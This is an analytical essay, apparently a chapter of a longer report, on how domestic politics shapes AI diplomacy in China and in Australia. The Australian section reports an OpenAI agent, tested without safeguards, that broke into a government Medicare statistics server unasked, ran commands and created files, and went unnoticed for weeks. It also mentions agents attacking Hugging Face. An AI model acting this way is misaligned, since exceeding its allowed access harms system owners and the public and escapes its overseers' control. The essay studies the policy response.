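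In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss studied public pressure on the Chinese government. She compared cases from 1985 to 2012 in which the government allowed or prevented protests against Japan or the United States, and she interviewed protesters and officials. Allowing a nationalist protest is risky for an authoritarian government because the protesters may turn on the government if it then gives way. Foreign diplomats can see this risk, so a protest makes the government's tough position more believable. Stopping a protest suggests the government wants to compromise.

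Two of Weiss's cases involve the United States. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, and Beijing let crowds attack American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. The authorities kept protesters off the streets and released the American crew after eleven days. Since Chinese people were angry on both occasions, Weiss infers that the government's choices explain much of the difference. But Beijing may have decided on its policy first and handled the protesters accordingly, in which case the protests expressed its position but did not constrain it.

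There have been no comparable large, widely reported street protests in China over AI, either against American chip controls or against talks with Washington. Nationalist rhetoric has come mainly from official and state-owned sources. After Amodei published his essay in September, Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). The accusation had some basis, since Amodei had also asked for tighter export controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Less than two weeks later, Xi agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States, and he appears to have faced no political consequences for it.

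On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with its new chip rules. Xi still went to the airport that week to welcome Trump in person for the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times says he had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power. China's account of their meeting left out the chip rules. A video of Trump looking out of his car at the night sky became popular on Chinese social media, where some people took it as a sign that he felt safe in China.

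Xi could move from threat to hospitality so quickly partly because the threat was vague, with no deadline or named penalty. Censorship also helped, since the authorities can remove posts that accuse the government of weakness. Nationalism has therefore not been much of an obstacle to AI talks so far. It could become one if Washington appeared to humiliate China, or if Beijing allowed protests to strengthen its bargaining position.

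Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the US-China relationship must not be "held hostage by domestic politics". He mentioned renewed anti-China sentiment in Washington as one of the dangers. Chinese officials negotiating with Trump have to consider American elections and congressional hearings, and may worry more about those than about opinion in China.

### The party congress expected in 2027

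The next party congress, due in the autumn of 2027, is the nearest thing China has to an electoral deadline. Xi will be 74, and for a fourth term as party leader he would need the cooperation of the senior officials whose own posts will be decided at the same time.

The congress could affect AI talks in opposite ways. Xi may want quiet relations with Washington while he arranges appointments, which would favour continuing the dialogue, but he may also avoid new concessions that critics could call weak. Ministers hoping for promotion have more reason to repeat his phrases about AI than to propose anything original to the Americans. An AI accident in China would be especially unwelcome that year, so officials might supervise companies more strictly but also report problems less honestly.

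In August 2022, two months before the previous party congress opened, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military meetings. This is a partial precedent, because China was retaliating for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and would probably have done so in any year. There is no sign that the 2027 congress determined the timing of the 2026 AI talks, which came after the release of Mythos and followed the schedule of Trump's meetings with Xi. A halt in the talks in mid-2027, without a new dispute to explain it, would be a clearer sign of the congress's influence.

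### What outsiders cannot see

Most evidence about Chinese motives consists of texts that the party approved for publication. Chen's article had several audiences, including lower officials who needed instructions and an American delegation preparing for a summit. Xi stressed national self-reliance when he spoke to the Politburo in 2025, and openness when he spoke to foreign guests in Shanghai in 2026. Both speeches may be sincere, but treating either as his private opinion would be a mistake.

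Leaks are also rare. Sullivan and Remler, the best-known witnesses to speak publicly about how China handled the Geneva talks, are both Americans. The claim that Chen's article reflects private thinking in Beijing comes from an unnamed US official. Historians of the 1978 Bonn summit could compare what Japanese officials from different ministries remembered, but no such accounts exist for China's decisions on AI.

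Without competitive elections, public opinion in China is hard to measure, and surveys cannot fill the gap. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for national rules in China, but their respondents live under censorship and have read mostly approved accounts of the subject. The lack of visible protest over AI is ambiguous too, because people may not care or may expect trouble if they speak up.

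### Why bargaining with Washington explains more

In Geneva in May 2024, China's delegation turned the discussion to export controls, which makes sense as bargaining. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It then invited China to discuss restraint in AI but refused to discuss the chips. Even a Chinese government with no domestic politics would have had reason to ask for something in return. It would also have wondered whether American warnings about AI were a way to keep China behind, and Sullivan thinks Chinese officials did see such proposals as a trap.

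Beliefs about the technology probably mattered as well. Sullivan says Chinese officials found talk of losing control "a bit abstract" because they were thinking about AI in factories and public services. Remler doubts they were so uninterested, and says China is behind at the frontier because it could not keep up. Sheehan attributes the gap to a shortage of money as well as chips. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Both accounts could be true, since people who cannot afford to build the most powerful systems may not worry much about controlling them.

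Domestic politics explains the change in China's position less well. Between Geneva and the September 2026 agreement, China had the same leader, the same ruling party and no national election. During those years a new American model alarmed both governments, Washington became willing to talk, and the two countries reached a trade truce that each wanted to protect. China has also withheld dialogue when relations worsened. In July 2024, two months after Geneva, it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

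Export controls cannot be the whole explanation either. In November 2026 Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington announced stricter chip rules, although his officials had made chips their main subject in Geneva. China may have felt less need to raise chips in the AI talks because it could press its case in the trade consultations. The AI talks also required very little of China, since an incident channel does not slow any Chinese company. Beijing might again demand chips in exchange for an agreement to cap training, which would slow those companies.

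The party's domestic concerns probably matter most in determining what China would refuse. Xi seems very unlikely to accept foreign inspectors with access to the data of Chinese AI companies, or rules that restricted the party's use of AI for censorship and surveillance. Within those limits, American concessions on chips might do more to win Beijing's agreement than warnings about losing control of AI. But a serious AI accident inside China could make the party want stronger safeguards even if Washington offered nothing in return.

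## Australia: an AI breach of a government portal and the pressure that followed

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and called for countries to act together on AI. But he had been asking for international rules before the public knew what had happened, and most of the known demands within Australia were for Australian laws. There is no documented link between the breach and a change in Australia's foreign policy.

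### From the breach to the hearing

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without its usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, partly from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The model first tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics portal's server without a password. It read program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

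The agent reached mostly aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the data to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed without being asked. The breach resembled a mild loss of control, and OpenAI did not notice it for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens non-public files on the Medicare portal |
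| 15 July | Albanese, unaware of the breach, announces national standards for AI |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 19–20 September | Albanese calls for a US–China agreement on AI |
| 21 September | Australia joins more than 20 governments in a statement on frontier AI |
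| 23 September | Albanese reveals the breach in New York |
| 24 September | He refers to it in his speech to the UN General Assembly |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 23 November | The government tables its emails and text messages |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government and had written to a generic address. The tabled documents show that the government was slow too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until the following afternoon. Staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

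The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese may therefore have disclosed it on the eve of his UN speech less for diplomatic reasons than out of fear that the company would announce it first.

Four days later the parliamentary inquiry on AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Sam Altman declined and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. "I want to begin with an apology," Kwon told the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company had wanted to establish the facts before contacting anyone. It now accepted, he said, that it should share even partial information. He also agreed that Australia might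 never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

### What Australians asked for

The breach dominated the headlines in Australia, where Medicare is a trusted institution. Albanese had opened his July speech on AI by praising Medicare. An attack on a less popular agency's statistics would probably have received less attention.

Most of the demands on record concerned what OpenAI had done and how Australian law should respond. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" and that OpenAI faced calls for legal repercussions. The government was considering a law requiring companies to report AI-related cyber incidents. Senator Fatima Payman, who had left Labor in 2024, put pressure on the government as well as the company by asking for the internal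 documents.

In the opposition's best-known contribution to the hearing, Andrew Hastie, an MP from the Liberal–National Coalition, gave Kwon 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers that AI was worth having. His question suggests that he saw the companies' problem as a lack of public trust in Australia, but it gives little indication of whether the Coalition wanted international rules.

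Artists and media organisations also used the hearings to press an older complaint, telling the committee that AI companies wanted to train models on their work without proper consent. The head of the Australian Recording Industry Association warned that artists would be "roadkill", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Parliament can deal with copyright by itself, so this complaint also added to the pressure for domestic law.

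Kwon came closer than his critics to asking for international action. He said that making the technology safe would take "a collective effort of like-minded countries as well as organisations", and he supported mandatory reporting in Australia and elsewhere. The appeal also served OpenAI's interests, because common rules are easier for a global company to follow than different rules in each country, and because it drew some attention away from the company's conduct.

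Polling cannot settle how the public reacted to the breach, because JWS Research conducted its survey in August, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about it. In that survey, 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 percent saw it as an opportunity, and 28 percent were conflicted. This shows that Albanese was speaking to an uneasy public in September, regardless of the breach's effect. The figures also don't separate people who wanted stricter national laws from people who wanted a treaty, and Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment on that question did not include Australia.

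### Australia's diplomacy before and after

Australia had supported international work on AI safety for years. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes and, unlike the United States and Britain, signed the Paris statement. Michael West Media's *‘Better world’* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to share its findings on AI risks with Australia and to work with the country's AI Safety Institute.

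International rules had nonetheless been a minor theme of Albanese's own AI policy. In his July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) promised a single national framework for large data centres, covering where companies could build them and how much power and water they could use. The government hoped to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027. He also created an Office of AI in his department and promised to protect artists. He mentioned cooperation with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but he did not call for international safety rules and said that "No Government can turn back the clock, or press pause on all of this."

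In September he put much more emphasis on international action. During a visit to Apple in California, he called for global rules and urged the United States and China to work on something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Sabah's *Avustralya’dan ABD ve Çin’e yapay zeka çağrısı*. Two days later in New York, he signed a joint statement that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Other signatories included Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026).

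The timing makes it doubtful that the breach caused such a large shift between July and September. Public anger cannot have caused it, because Australians did not hear about the breach until 23 September. Private alarm could have, since Albanese's office found out about the breach on the same weekend that he made his appeal. But his government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). By then he had signed the joint statement, and more than 20 governments probably needed longer than a weekend to agree on its wording.

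Alarm about new AI capabilities explains Albanese's signature about as well as it explains those of the other leaders. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the Australian case as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. If it was, the leaders of Canada, Finland and the other signatory countries signed without a publicly known breach of their own to respond to. Like Albanese, they had seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face in July and heard the heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown in September.

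He also had diplomatic reasons to speak up. Australia was campaigning for a seat on the UN Security Council, and taking a prominent position on a subject that worries many governments can help a middle power win votes. Albanese had earlier offered Australia as a "calm, constructive voice" between Washington and Beijing, in remarks that were not about AI (Smith, *Anthony Albanese calls for US-China dialogue, Australia to play ‘constructive middle power’*). He told the General Assembly that the UN's mission could not be left to the great powers (Global Issues, *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law*, 2026).

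His government's record on social media gave him another motive. Australia had banned accounts for children under 16, and by July, he said, more than 20 countries had introduced or were introducing their own age limits. He hoped to repeat this success with AI. Under this approach, Australia passes a law first and then persuades other countries to copy it, which requires much less bargaining than a treaty.

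The breach gave Albanese a vivid example for an argument he already planned to make at the UN. Before he disclosed it, FBC News' *Albanese at odds with Trump on calls to slow down AI* had reported that he would tell a UN meeting on child protection that countries could not manage AI alone. The day after the disclosure, he told the General Assembly that the agent's intrusion was unacceptable and cited the AI companies' own warnings about developing the technology too fast without safeguards, according to Infobae's *Albanese reclama ante la ONU "salvaguardas" para la IA tras la infiltración* (2026).

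It is less clear what Australia did abroad after the speeches. Albanese took his complaint directly to Altman, but it is unknown whether he also raised it with President Trump, whom he expected to see at a dinner for visiting leaders the night before the disclosure. Australia could also have raised the matter at the APEC summit in November, and its AI Safety Institute could have shared the case with its counterparts in other countries, but there is no confirmed account of either. Governments often handle such contacts quietly, so documents released later could change this account.

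### Why domestic law may have absorbed the pressure

Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the government said that no personal information had leaked. Cyprus Mail lists earlier Australian data breaches that were far worse for the people affected. The 2022 attack on the telephone company Optus exposed the records of 9.5 million people, and the 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed those of about 12.9 million. Australians were used to seeing such breaches as failures of security and corporate responsibility, usually addressed through investigations and new laws.

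The Australian government also acted at home. It set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether Australian law was adequate for AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Work on AI legislation was already under way, and Information Age judged that the breach had given the Labor government "more fuel" to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. A minister facing angry questions could point to these measures without waiting for other countries to agree.

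Pressure on the company also brought quick results. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had begun monitoring its models in real time during training tests, had promised to notify victims immediately, and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. A negotiation between governments would have taken much longer to produce a similar change, but OpenAI can abandon a voluntary practice at any time.

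But domestic law deals poorly with the cause of this breach. Under a reporting requirement, Canberra would learn of an incident sooner, but only once the company had noticed it, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice this one. Standards for AI products sold in Australia might not cover an unreleased model that a foreign company was testing internally. Prosecution would also be difficult, because nobody appears to have told the agent to break in and the people responsible for it are mostly abroad. Only the United States could easily require American companies to secure their models during testing, so the breach was a good argument for international action, though it produced little visible demand for it.

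### The limits on a country without a frontier developer

A government with no frontier AI company can ask for strict international limits at little political risk. Australia has no equivalent of OpenAI to fund a campaign against the prime minister for proposing a US–China pact. In Putnam's terms, Australia's win-set is large, but that matters little if the United States and China, which would have to restrain themselves, do not want the agreement. Two days before Albanese spoke at the General Assembly, Trump told it that governments should encourage AI instead of curtailing it.

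The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognised five nuclear powers and required everyone else to do without the weapons. An AI treaty modelled on it would leave the United States and China in charge and place most of the duties on countries like Australia. Albanese presumably had in mind a treaty with wide membership that also bound the strongest powers, which would be harder to agree.

Australia also needs American companies' AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia must keep its access to frontier AI because weaker models will not be enough when competitors and attackers use the best ones. *AI in Australia's interests* (Kim and Brown, 2026), published before the breach was disclosed, warns that relying on overseas providers leaves the country exposed. The breach arguably supports that warning, but building more capacity at home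 would take years and would not stop a foreign AI agent from attacking a government website.

Australia also relies on its alliance with the United States for defence and plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines. Its social media laws had already caused friction with Washington. Albanese kept asking for guardrails after Trump had rejected them, but these ties may have affected his tone and his choice of target. He was much blunter about OpenAI than about Trump. In an interview quoted in *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (Johnson, 2026), he said, "President Trump, of course, will act in the interests of the United States," and then added that everyone also had to act for humanity.

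The alliance also limits what Australia can do with China. In July 2025 Albanese neither accepted nor rejected a Chinese offer to cooperate on AI (Olbrycht-Palmer, in *PM unclear on Chinese AI offer amid Trump turbulence*). China's ambassador later called Australia's reluctance a "great pity" and said that Australia had to stand with the Americans on defence, according to The Nightly's *Beijing’s envoy says Australia’s resistance to AI collaboration ‘great pity’*. The ambassador had an obvious interest in portraying Australia as a follower. But Albanese was urging Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI, which his own government had been wary of doing.

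Australia has more influence over AI companies than over the governments that host them. In July Albanese argued that AI needs land and energy, which Australia has plenty of, so the country could set its terms before companies built their data centres. But the companies also have influence over Australia, because Labor wants their investment and they want looser copyright rules. Albanese said in July that training AI on artists' work without their control was theft, yet in September he did not rule out changing copyright law to attract AI companies.

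Other governments may soon have similar complaints. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If many of these are public bodies, Australia could find other governments willing to support a common rule on how quickly AI companies must report a breach to a foreign government. Such a rule would require far less of the United States and China than a treaty on frontier AI. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting.
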